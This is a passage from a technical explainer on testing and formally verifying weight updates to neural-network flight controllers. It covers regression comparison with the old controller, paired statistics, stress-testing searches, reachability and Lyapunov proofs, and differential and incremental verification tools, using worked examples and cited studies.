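Engineers learn most about new weights, however they were produced, by flying both the old and new controllers, first in simulation and later on real equipment, and comparing the flights case by case. They look mainly for regressions, which are cases that the old controller handled and the new one does not. An update can have many regressions and still score better on average. The procedure below applies to weights that stay fixed after testing, because a controller that adapts in flight soon differs from the version that engineers tested.

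### Behaviour to keep

Engineers should start by writing down what the update must preserve. The written requirements, such as pointing accuracy or a speed limit, are easy to identify. Operators and neighbouring systems also rely on behaviours of the old controller that nobody specified, such as turning equally well in both directions. To find these behaviours, engineers can ask the people responsible for each neighbouring system what they assume about the controller, then measure the old controller over many simulated and real flights.

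The two-neuron network shows how such a list works. The limits here are invented, and the last column gives the results of raising one weight from 2 to 2.5:

| Quantity | Who relies on it | Incumbent | Limit for an update | Altered weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from +4° to within 1° | Mission requirement | 2.0 s | 2.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Peak turn rate per degree of error | Safe-mode monitor | 0.50°/s | 0.55°/s | 0.58°/s |
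| Left–right difference in peak turn rate | Operators' planning | 0% | 5% | 16% |

The altered network meets the only written requirement and breaks both of the unwritten ones.

### Scenarios across the operating domain

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the controller has to work. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, recommend listing every external condition the system may meet and how often each is likely to occur. They wrote this for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, but the advice applies equally to a flight controller.

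From this list, engineers can build two sets of scenarios. One is the regression suite, a fixed collection of difficult cases: past failures, incidents, and conditions at the edges of the domain. It should also include combinations of conditions. Lanus and Freeman (2025) propose combinatorial testing for exploring the limits within which an AI system works, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*. For example, wind, battery charge, payload and sensor noise at three levels each give 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenarios include every pair of levels from any two of these conditions. These nine can reveal a failure that needs both strong wind and a low battery, but may miss one that also needs a heavy payload.

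The other set is a random sample, which engineers need to estimate failure rates. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), each case must be as likely to appear in the test as in real operation. The regression suite doesn't meet this condition because it deliberately contains a larger share of difficult cases than real operation does.

Some scenarios should stay hidden from the developers until the final test. Gariel and colleagues say an independent party should ideally collect this set. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may already have calibrated a system to pass its test. If a team retrains after every failure and reruns the same 10,000 scenarios, a pass eventually shows only that the controller handles those scenarios. New random seeds make it easy to generate fresh scenarios, but the simulator's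 errors remain in all of them.

### The same scenarios and seeds for both versions

Both versions should fly each scenario with the same random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator, so they meet the same gusts and sensor noise. Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends it for finding behaviour that got worse between versions of an autonomous system.

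Testing both controllers on the same scenarios makes a regression easier to detect than testing them on separate random samples. For example, the update to the single-neuron controller cut its region of attraction from 5.0 to 4.5. If starting distances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, the old controller fails about 9 of 10,000 flights and the updated one about 27. With separate samples, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 370 comparisons. With shared scenarios, the outcomes differ in 18 flights, and the updated controller fails in all of them. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about once in 130,000 comparisons.

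Even with a shared seed, if one version's flight makes the simulator draw an extra random number, every later gust can differ between the two flights. Engineers can avoid this by giving each source of disturbance its own random number generator and tying its values to the time step.

### Equal failure rates with 15 regressions

Suppose an incumbent and its update fly the same 10,000 scenarios, with these results:

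| | Update succeeds | Update fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent succeeds** | 9,965 | 15 |
| **Incumbent fails** | 15 | 5 |

Each version fails 20 times, a rate of 0.2 per cent. The standard paired test, McNemar's test, uses only the 30 scenarios in which one version failed and the other didn't. If the versions were equally reliable, each would fail in about half of these, and here each failed in exactly 15. The difference would be significant at the 5 per cent level only if the same version had failed in at least 21 of the 30.

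The true failure rates may still differ. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends about 0.11 percentage points either way, so the updated controller's true failure rate could be 50 per cent higher than the old one's. The two versions also behave differently, since 15 flights that succeeded with the old controller fail with the updated one. Researchers who study updates to image classifiers call such cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all cases, which is 0.15 per cent here.

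In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in tests of a video model. In each of 506 tests, the model had to pick the physically possible video from a pair, under four settings. They changed only the test software, not the weights. Fixing a bug in the scoring moved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points but changed the outcome of 11 tests, 5 for the worse and 6 for the better. Another revision changed 214 outcomes, 114 of them for the worse, while accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Accuracy rose only because more tests ended in a 2–2 tie, which the calculation left out. The number of tests with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226.

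Two revisions to the test software for one model do not show how often this happens, but they are a good reason to record the versions of the simulator and scoring software along with the weights. If either program has changed since the old controller's last test, engineers should test the old controller again too.

### Inspecting and weighing regressions

Some of the 15 regressions may be due to chance. When a flight is close to a limit, tiny changes in the weights can reverse the outcome, as the experiments of Block and colleagues showed. Engineers can rerun each scenario 100 times with slightly different starting states and gusts. If both controllers fail about half the time, the original difference means little. If the old controller never fails and the updated one fails 90 times, the regression is real. The 15 apparent repairs need the same check, or the comparison will be biased in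 favour of the update.

The next step is to look for a common cause. Suppose 12 of the 15 regressions happened in strong wind with a low battery, a combination that occurs in 200 of the 10,000 scenarios. The updated controller then fails in 6 per cent of the scenarios with those conditions, 30 times its overall rate. Because the engineers chose this group after seeing the results, they should check the finding with new scenarios of the same kind.

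The consequences of the failures also matter. Suppose all 15 of the incumbent's own failures end in safe mode and lose a day of work each, while two of the update's 15 destroy the vehicle and the other 13 lose a day each. If losing the vehicle is as bad as losing 1,000 days of work, the incumbent's failures lose 15 days and the update's lose the equivalent of 2,013. Familiarity matters too, because operators may have procedures for the incumbent's known weaknesses but none for the update's new ones.

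Engineers can then add the failed scenarios to the training data and retrain, exclude those conditions from the operating domain, or accept the regression and record why. Whichever they choose, they should add the scenarios to the regression suite.

### An acceptance rule fixed beforehand

The approving authority should set the acceptance rule before anyone sees results, since it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a particular failure doesn't count. A reasonable rule might require that:

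- the update passes every case in the regression suite that the incumbent passed, unless a named person approves an exception in writing
- it stays within the limits on the list of behaviour to keep
- no regression destroys the vehicle
- the upper confidence limit on any increase in the failure rate stays below a stated margin.

"No significant difference" is a poor substitute for the last condition because it is easier to meet with a smaller test. If an update failed 2 per cent of flights, ten times the incumbent's rate, a test with 100 scenarios would typically show about two regressions, which is not statistically significant. With a margin, a small test leaves a wide interval, so the update fails the condition. In the 10,000-scenario example, narrowing the interval to 0.05 percentage points either way would take about 46,000 scenarios.

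The rule must also specify when testing stops. If engineers run an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first significant result, they will find a difference about 19 per cent of the time when none exists. Sequential tests allow for these repeated looks. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for comparing robot controllers, which needs fewer trials when the controllers differ widely than when they perform similarly. It assumes that the new controller is no better than the old one until the trials show otherwise. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to finer measures than success or failure, which also reduces the number of trials. These reductions matter most on real hardware, where each trial is expensive.

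### How many runs a target needs

If each flight fails with probability p, the chance that n independent flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 flights without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller meets a target of one failure in 1,000 flights. If one flight fails, they need about 4,700 flights in total. A run of 1,000 flights without a failure is weak evidence, because a controller that fails on average once in 1,000 flights has a 37 per cent chance of completing it.

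Testing for a failure rate of one in a billion, a figure used for catastrophic failures of large aircraft, takes three billion successes. If the rate is per flight hour, 1,000 vehicles flying around the clock would need about 340 years to finish the test. Simulation is faster, since 1,000 processors could finish three billion ten-minute flights in about three weeks if each flight takes 0.6 seconds to simulate. But the result would apply only to the simulator, and nobody can check a wind model to one part in a billion.

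The rule also assumes that the flights are independent. If 3,000 simulated flights use 30 recordings of real wind, with 100 starting states each, they contain only 30 independent samples of wind. For failures that depend on the wind, the upper limit is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) discusses a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, for the case where no failures have occurred. The formula is valid, but it requires about 1.5 million flights to support a target failure rate of one in 1,000 because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. The survey also describes other ways to judge whether testing is complete, such as measuring how much of the range of possible disturbances or reachable states the tests have covered.

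### Flight hours under the old weights

An operator whose vehicles have flown 30,000 hours without a failure can claim an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 10,000 hours, but those hours tested only the old controller. The single-neuron update could fail on its first flight from a start at 4.7 even if the old controller had never failed from there.

Operators normally build confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. It proposes requiring enough evidence to justify the first six months with a small fleet, then using the record from those months to justify the next six with a larger one. Changing the weights interrupts this process because the existing record comes from a controller that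 is no longer in service.

The hours flown with the old controller still show how the airframe, sensors and actuators perform, and their logs provide realistic scenarios. They can also support some initial confidence in the update, though only indirectly. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing such confidence on the proportion of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that later turned out to be sound. If past updates justify 90 per cent confidence that the new one fails at most once in 10,000 flights, about 830 successful flights are enough for 95 per cent confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000, even under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that initial belief. Without the earlier evidence, the operator would need 3,000. The saving depends entirely on the 90 per cent figure, and few operators have changed a flight network's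 weights often enough to justify it.

### Searching for failures

Random scenarios are an inefficient way to find rare failures. Adaptive stress testing searches for them instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use a learning algorithm that chooses the disturbances, such as gusts, at each step of a simulated flight. The algorithm receives the following reward:

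- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a bonus if the vehicle failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it avoided failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the highest-scoring flight is the most probable of those that end in failure. The algorithm builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried and explores the promising branches more often. It only needs to set the simulator's random seeds and read the results, so it works even without access to the controller's code.

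In calm conditions, both versions of the single-neuron controller recover from a start at 4.0. With a random gust at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the updated version fails about once in 2,200 flights and the old one about once in 60 billion. The most likely sequence of gusts that defeats the updated version pushes away from the target at every step, starting at about 0.18 and shrinking by a sixth each time. The old version recovers from the same gusts. A search can look for this sequence directly.

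To compare versions, Lee and colleagues run two simulators with the same seeds. The search's reward is high when the new system fails and the old one does not. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, against its predecessor, TCAS. This form of ACAS X was not a neural network, but the comparison works the same way. From 2,700 starting encounters, the search returned 27,000 flight paths, of which 28 contained a near-collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS. With the roles reversed, it found 39 with a near-collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X.

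In large random simulations, the same version of ACAS X had reduced the risk of near-collision by 17 to 54 per cent, so it was a clear improvement overall despite these regressions. Lee and colleagues attributed some of the regressions to ACAS X warning pilots later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. They judged all 28 encounters to be very rare in operation, and assessing them meant weighing them against the benefit of fewer unnecessary alerts.

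A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none, because the algorithm may have missed them. The counts of 28 and 39 are not failure rates, because the algorithm was looking for failures. The estimated likelihood of a failure also depends on the model of the disturbances. For example, the pilots in the simulator did not react to early traffic alerts, so some of the sudden manoeuvres found in other tests of ACAS X are even rarer than the model implies. Still, with the same computing time, random simulation of 100 encounters found no near-collisions, while the search found more as it ran longer.

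Engineers can use importance sampling to turn the results of a search into a failure rate. They simulate dangerous gusts more often than they occur, then give those results less weight to compensate. In the single-neuron example, simulating 1,000 flights centred on the most dangerous gust sequence gives an estimate of the update's failure rate with a standard error of about 6 per cent of its value. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 600,000 flights for the same precision. Moss and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combine importance sampling with a statistical model that predicts where failures lie. They report that an autonomous cargo aircraft project is using the method to supplement the certification of its machine-learning components.

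### From the flight processor to real hardware

The network that flies may differ slightly from the one engineers tested on a desktop computer, for example because they rounded its weights to fit a smaller processor. Gariel and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance on the version that will run on the vehicle, or showing that the difference is acceptably small.

The time the updated controller takes to run also needs checking. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) explains that processors built for space are typically outdated and less capable than current ones. An update that keeps the network's layout needs the same number of multiplications and should take about as long to run. A larger network takes longer, and one of the hover networks tested by Izzo and colleagues became unstable with a delay of only 24 milliseconds.

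In a processor-in-the-loop test, the flight processor runs the network in closed loop with a vehicle simulated on a separate computer. Feeding the processor recorded observations instead would show whether the software runs, but not how the vehicle responds to the network's commands. Hardware-in-the-loop tests add real components such as the control board, reaction wheels and sensors.

### The Aerospace Corporation's satellite tests

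*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes how The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, and its partners took a network through these stages. The network had to point a sensor on a small satellite in a required direction while keeping it at least 45° away from the Sun. It issued target attitudes, which the satellite's existing control system carried out.

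| Stage | Tests | Errors described |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Thousands | None individually |
| Flight processor with simulator | 10 | Commands too frequent; targets miscalculated |
| Control board and reaction wheels added | 8 | None individually |

The ten processor tests showed that the network sent new targets before the satellite had settled from the last manoeuvre, so the team reduced the command rate. The tests also exposed an error in the calculation of the target attitudes. Both problems involved the connection between the network and the rest of the satellite, so thousands more simple simulations might not have found them. The simple simulations did let the team stress-test the network and change its design quickly.

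The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced in July that the network had controlled the satellite in orbit. The laboratory had uploaded the network by radio after launch, as an operator would upload an update. According to Hobbs and colleagues, pointing and Sun avoidance closely matched the ground tests. The attitude error was mostly below 5°, and the largest discrepancies occurred as the satellite settled after large turns.

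However, Hobbs and colleagues produced the plotted comparison after the flight, by rerunning the ground tests with the actual initial conditions. They explain that nobody can know these conditions precisely enough in advance, so tests before a flight can predict only trends and likely ranges. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the simulators reproduce the satellite's motion from known initial conditions, at least for this kind of manoeuvre, but weaker evidence of how well the team could have predicted the flight.

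An error of several degrees would also hide many regressions, so a single flight might not reveal that an update had worsened pointing by 1°. Running both versions in the same simulator is more sensitive because some of the simulator's errors affect both equally. This helps less when the two versions take the vehicle into different states.

There were far too few hardware tests to estimate a failure rate. Even eight successes out of eight would leave an upper limit of 31 per cent on that rate. The team had also not yet injected faults, such as a failing sensor or wheel, into the hardware tests. Because so few tests are available, Hobbs and colleagues recommend using them for high-risk scenarios or final flight designs. For an update, the tests should include the scenarios where the new controller did worst in simulation compared with the old one. They should also include large turns, where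 the team's simulators were least accurate. Both controllers should run every test.

The first flights with new weights serve a similar purpose to the scripted development flights described in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), which provide engineering data for improving a system and are not intended to show that it meets strict safety requirements. Once the system is reasonably mature, ordinary airline pilots fly it in operational trials, which last for an extended period and involve unscripted encounters. Hobbs and colleagues expect the next step for satellite operators to be periodic updates trained on the ground, but add that nobody has yet established concrete steps for verifying them.

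## Proving limits on what the updated controller can do

Tests show what the updated controller did on the flights that engineers ran. A proof covers every state in a stated set, including states that no test visited. In exchange, it covers only the property that engineers wrote down and, if it concerns the vehicle's motion, only a mathematical model of the vehicle. Different kinds of proof answer different questions:

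| Question | Kind of proof | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Can any observation in the operating domain produce a command beyond a limit? | Output bounds for one network | Network only |
| How far can the update's command differ from the incumbent's? | Differential verification | Network only |
| Where can the vehicle be after 20 seconds? | Reachability | Closed loop, for a fixed time |
| Does the vehicle always return to its target? | Lyapunov function | Closed loop, for unlimited time |
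| Can the vehicle ever enter a forbidden state? | Barrier function or invariant set | Closed loop, for unlimited time |

The first two need no model of the vehicle, so they are easier to obtain. But two versions of a controller can have opposite outcomes even if their commands never differ by more than 0.1, as happened with the single-neuron controller.

### Reachability

Reachability analysis calculates which states the closed loop can reach from a set of starting states. The software bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the set, then applies the plant's equations to those states and commands. This produces a new set that contains every possible next state, and the software repeats the process from there. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no flight that begins in the starting set can reach one.

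The calculated sets are usually larger than the true ones, because the true ones are too complicated to store. This excess can grow at every step. Take the scalar loop xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ + uₖ with u = −tanh(x), and all starts within 0.5 of the target. The term 1.2x then lies within ±0.6 and the command within ±0.46, so adding the two intervals puts the next state within ±1.06. The true limit is ±0.14, because the command always opposes the deviation. Treating the two as separate intervals loses this connection:

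| Step | True limit | Limit from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 5.13 |

After four steps, every real flight has almost reached the target, but the calculation can't rule out that the vehicle has left the region of attraction.

Better methods preserve the dependence of the command on the state. Within 0.5 of the target, the command equals −0.924x with an error of at most 0.014. The next state is therefore 0.276x ± 0.014, which lies within ±0.152. Zonotopes extend this idea to many variables. A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus a weighted sum of unknowns between −1 and 1, which preserves the dependence between variables that share an unknown.

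### The gliding-drone study

Kessler and colleagues tried to verify their controller for a centimetre-scale gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and has to follow a straight, descending line. They wanted to prove that it eventually stays within a fixed distance of the line from any start, but none of their tools could express this. Marabou, which analyses neural networks, does not support differential equations, and CORA, a reachability tool, cannot cover unlimited time. They therefore split the task in two.

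Kessler and colleagues used Marabou to examine the network alone. One property required a nose-down command whenever the drone was more than a certain distance above the line. For the original network, they could prove this only for distances of 46 or more, although the drone's horizontal position ranged only from about 0.5 to 42. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst small changes to its data, reduced the distance to 30. For the matching nose-up property, the distance was 42 for both networks. They consider such wide margins useless in practice. Another property required commands to stay moderate near the line, and it failed for both networks at every distance they tried.

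Kessler and colleagues used CORA to analyse the closed loop over 20 seconds. They proved that the adversarially trained network brings the drone to within 2 units of the line from any starting height between 1.43 and 4.29. For the original network, the calculated set of states extended beyond this margin. This does not prove that the drone would miss, since the set may include states the drone can't reach. The two networks had the same layout and training data, but the proof for one set of weights did not apply to the other. Kessler and colleagues caution that the original network may also have learned the task less well.

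Even the successful proof covers only a very narrow set of starting states, because the other five state variables each had a single starting value. When the team gave more of them a range of starting values, the calculated set grew exponentially until the program crashed. They also had to simplify the aerodynamic equations, divide the range of heights into smaller pieces and use time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs still took over eight hours. The network has only 77 parameters, and Kessler and colleagues attribute these difficulties mainly to the many non-linear terms in the equations of motion. Their model is two-dimensional and has no turbulence.

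### Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

To prove limits that hold indefinitely, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, the kind of energy-like quantity used in the proof for adaptive controllers. With fixed weights, this function depends only on the vehicle's state, and it must fall at every step until the vehicle reaches its target.

For the scalar loop with u = −a · tanh(x/a), the distance from the target will do. The command never pushes the vehicle past the target, so a start at distance x leads to the distance 1.2x − a · tanh(x/a). This is smaller than x if

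a · tanh(x/a) > 0.2x

With a = 1, the condition holds for all distances up to 4.9, so every start within 4.9 returns.

For tasks with no fixed end state, such as avoiding other aircraft, engineers can use an invariant set. This is a set of states that includes every permitted start and no forbidden state, and that the vehicle cannot leave in any step. A barrier function describes the border of such a set. Invariant sets can also account for disturbances. If gusts move the scalar vehicle by up to 0.1 per step, it may never settle on the target. But whenever it is within 4.4 of the target, the incumbent (a = 1) brings it to within 4.28 before the gust, which leaves it within 4.38 afterwards. A vehicle that starts within 4.4 of the target therefore stays within that distance.

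All these proofs use the old controller's weights, so an update invalidates them. The update may still be safe, but engineers have to repeat the check. With a = 0.9, the vehicle diverges from a start at 4.7, and a gust of 0.1 can push it from 4.4 to 4.48. Distance still works as a Lyapunov function in this case, but only up to about 4.5 instead of 5. It therefore makes sense to try the old function on the new weights first, since checking a candidate is usually much easier than finding one.

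### Bounding the difference between two networks

Comparing commands at chosen observations can miss the largest difference between the two networks. Differential verification bounds that difference over a whole region of observations. Subtracting one network's range of commands from the other's also gives a bound, but a loose one. In the two-neuron example, for errors up to 4° and turn rates up to 3°/s in either direction, the incumbent's commands lie between −17 and 17°/s² and the altered network's between −19 and 17°/s². Subtracting these ranges shows only that the difference lies between −36 and 34°/s².

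*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the updated network and follows the difference from layer to layer. In the example, the sums in the first neuron differ by 0.5e, which is at most 2. Replacing negative sums with zero cannot increase this difference, and the second neuron is unchanged, so the commands differ by at most 2°/s². The true difference lies between −2 and 1.8°/s².

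If the resulting bound is too large, ReluDiff tests sample inputs for a real violation. If it finds none, it uses the difference between the networks' gradients to choose which input range to divide, then repeats the calculation on the parts. ReluDiff works only for networks with the same layout.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff by rounding weights from 32 to 16 bits. It proved 745 of 842 properties, while neither of the two general-purpose tools they tried proved more than 413. On one set of 42 collision-avoidance problems, ReluDiff took 47 seconds, while ReluVal, one of those two tools, took over six hours. On the largest networks, which had four layers of 1,024 neurons and took images as input, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 properties when every pixel could vary. Dividing the input ranges works best with few inputs, so it suits flight controllers.

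Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replaced the intervals with zonotopes. Their tool, VeryDiff, carries one zonotope through the layers for each network and a third for the difference between the two networks, which starts at zero because both receive the same input. Their updates were larger than rounding, since they removed connections from the networks and in some cases trained them further.

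| Networks | Proofs by VeryDiff | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 150 | 121 | 15 times |
| Handwritten digits | 352 | 175 | 517 times |

α,β-CROWN is a leading general-purpose verifier. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on one preparatory step. It was also better at finding real violations in the digit networks, with 110 against 62, so it is worth running both tools. VeryDiff's advantage can shrink as the weights move further apart, so it may help less with a heavily fine-tuned controller than with a rounded one. It also gives no advantage in proving that two networks always choose the same option from a list, as a collision-avoidance system does when it selects a manoeuvre. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) carries the technique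 over to a different problem, how robust a network is to changes in its input.

Both tools cover only the network, but engineers can combine their results with a proof about the incumbent. If they have proved that the incumbent's closed loop tolerates any extra command up to ε, and differential verification shows that the update's commands differ from the incumbent's by at most ε, the same guarantee applies to the update. For the scalar loop, the commands for a = 1 and a = 0.9 differ by at most 0.1. The earlier table for bounded corrections shows that with any extra command up to 0.1, the incumbent recovers from about 4.5 and ends within 0.13 of the target. The same results hold for the update, so engineers don't have to analyse the plant again.

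Under the updated controller, the system returns all the way to the target, but the argument can't prove this because it treats the difference between the two networks as the worst possible disturbance. The argument could still save a lot of work for a vehicle like the glider, where the plant took hours to analyse. Engineers would do one long calculation with some margin for the incumbent controller, then a much shorter check of the network for each update.

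### Reusing the incumbent's proof

Many verifiers use branch and bound. If they can't settle a question directly, they split it into two cases, such as a neuron being active or inactive, and continue until they have settled every case. Finding useful splits takes most of the effort. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of splits from the original network's proof and uses it to start the proof for the updated network. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time.

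IVAN reuses only the list of cases and checks each one again with the new weights, so the new proof is as reliable as one from scratch. In a small example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations. Starting from the old cases reduces this to five, and removing a poor split reduces it to three.

The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43 times. A proof that took ten hours for the existing network might therefore take three or four for the updated one. Both networks must have the same layout, and the proof again covers only the network.

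*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a verifier that instead saves combinations of active and inactive neurons that an earlier proof ruled out. The paper shows that the verifier can safely reuse these combinations on a narrower version of the same problem. That argument does not extend to a weight update, because the new weights can allow a combination that the old weights ruled out.

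### Approving a range of weights

Engineers can also prove a property for a whole range of weights before anyone trains an update. Suppose the approving authority requires that the scalar vehicle return from every start within 4.4. The distance shrinks as long as a · tanh(x/a) is greater than 0.2x. At a = 0.9 and x = 4.4, the condition holds because the two sides are 0.8999 and 0.88. It also holds for every smaller distance, because the curve a · tanh(x/a) and the line 0.2x both start at zero and the curve bends downwards. Increasing a raises the curve, so the condition still holds. The vehicle therefore returns from every start within 4.4 if a is at least 0.9, and an update that keeps a in that range needs no new proof of this property.

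Training would not normally keep the neuron's two weights tied together through a. With separate weights p and q and the bias fixed at zero, the command is −q · tanh(px). The vehicle gets closer to the target if q · tanh(px) is between 0.2x and 2.2x, since a stronger command would carry it too far past the target. Commands stay within these limits for all distances up to 4.4 if p is between 0.9 and 1.4 and q is between 0.9 and 1.5. The weakest command at 4.4 is then 0.899, above the required 0.88, and no command exceeds 1.4 · 1.5 · x = 2.1x. To approve an update, software only has to check that p and q are within these ranges.

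The vehicle gets closer to the target at every step with any permitted weights, so the weights can even change during the flight. But the proof doesn't cover how long the return takes. From 4.4, the incumbent comes within 0.1 of the target in 13 steps, and the update with a = 0.9 takes 22. If another system relies on arrival within 15 steps, engineers need a separate proof or test.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, automated this kind of proof for networks in a closed loop. They studied Bayesian networks, in which each weight has a mean and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. They start with a narrow range around the means and train a second network to mark out an invariant set. A solver then searches for a state inside the set and permitted weights that together lead out of it. It also checks that the set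 contains all the starts and no forbidden states. If the solver finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and try again. If it finds none, the proof is complete, and they try a wider range of weights. The widest ranges they could prove were:

| Simulated task | State variables | Only later layers vary | All layers vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | 2 | ±2σ in 760 s | ±0.5σ in 96 s |
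| Inverted pendulum | 2 | ±2σ in 40 s | ±1.5σ in 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 3 | ±2σ in 154 s | ±1.5σ in 225 s |

These proofs hold for unlimited time, even if the weights change at every step. Lechner and colleagues suggest moving the weights back into the proven range after each training step. That would suit on-board adaptation, where nobody can inspect each new set of weights. However, their tasks have only two or three state variables and piecewise linear equations of motion. If the search fails, the range may still be safe, because the method cannot prove a range unsafe.

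*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea to retraining. Engineers first list every state in which some action is dangerous, along with the safe actions in that state. The software then calculates the largest box it can find around the current controller's weights in which the network chooses a safe action in every listed state. After each retraining step, it clips every weight to the box.

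They tested this on small grid worlds, including one in which the controller has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They trained a network on one arrangement of holes, retrained it on another, and then returned it to the first:

| Retraining method | Dangerous states handled safely | Attempts at the first lake without a fall | Attempts that reached the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
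| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| Clipping to the proven box | 100% | 100% | 90% |

All three methods learned the second lake perfectly. But guaranteeing safety does not preserve performance. In a game about collecting apples and avoiding poisoned ones, the network with clipped weights stayed safe on the original task, but its score fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain fine-tuning. The box also may not contain a good controller for the new task.

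The method works without equations of motion but requires a complete list of dangerous states and actions. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers would have to divide them into a finite grid and justify treating all states in a cell alike. The interval method used to calculate the box becomes less precise in deeper networks, which makes the box smaller.

### Provable repair

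If an update fails on a few known cases, engineers can calculate a correction instead of training again. Provable repair looks for a small weight change, often in only one layer, that guarantees the required output in those cases. If only the last layer changes, the command is a weighted sum of fixed numbers, so each requirement becomes a linear equation or inequality that standard software can solve.

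For example, the altered two-neuron network gives a command of 0 at an error of +4° and a turn rate of −3°/s, where the incumbent gives +1. Both neurons output 1 in this case, so the command is the sum of the two output weights, −1 and +1. The smallest weight change that gives +1 moves them to −0.5 and +1.5. This repairs the listed case exactly, but it also changes the command at rest from −10 to −5 at +4° and from +8 to +12 at −4°.

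Engineers can add those states to the requirements. To match the incumbent's commands of −8 and +8 in those states, the output weights must be −0.8 and +1, but these weights give only +0.2 in the case that needed repair. No choice of output weights satisfies all three requirements, so the repair has to change the first layer.

A repair of this kind covers only the network's commands in the listed cases. It does not show how the vehicle will fly, even from those states, because the vehicle soon enters others. The repaired network therefore counts as another update, and Ugare and colleagues list repair among the changes that normally require verification from scratch.

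### The size of the vehicle and the accuracy of its model

In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) judged formal verifiers too slow for real aerospace models and limited to small networks with simple layouts. They preferred to estimate failure rates statistically. Their example was a vision system for landing, and vision models of this kind often have millions of parameters. Many flight controllers are small enough for the tools described here, but these tools do not directly cover networks with memory, such as Eschmann and colleagues' quadrotor network.

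Durand and colleagues also excluded controllers that learn in service, because the vehicle would be flying with an unverified model. Proving limits across a range of weights addresses this objection in principle, but the closed-loop examples so far are much simpler than a real drone.

The number of state variables limits these proofs more than the size of the network does. If software divides the range of each variable into ten parts, two variables give 100 boxes, six give a million, and twelve give a trillion. At a millisecond per box, six variables would take about 17 minutes and twelve about 32 years. Good tools divide only where they need to, but the gliding-drone study shows how quickly the computation can still become unmanageable. Engineers can reduce the number of variables by proving a property for one axis at a time, if they can bound how strongly the axes affect each other.

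All the closed-loop proofs also depend on the plant model. The scalar proof assumes that the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step without control. If the real factor is 1.25, the update with a = 0.9 recovers only from starts within about 3.6, and a start at 4.4 diverges even though the proof covered it. Engineers can allow for this by proving the property for a range of models. For any factor between 1.15 and 1.25 and any a of at least 0.9, every start within 3.5 returns. They still need flight data to show that the real factor lies in that range, and damage or a heavier payload could later move it outside.

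## Limiting the harm a bad update can do in flight

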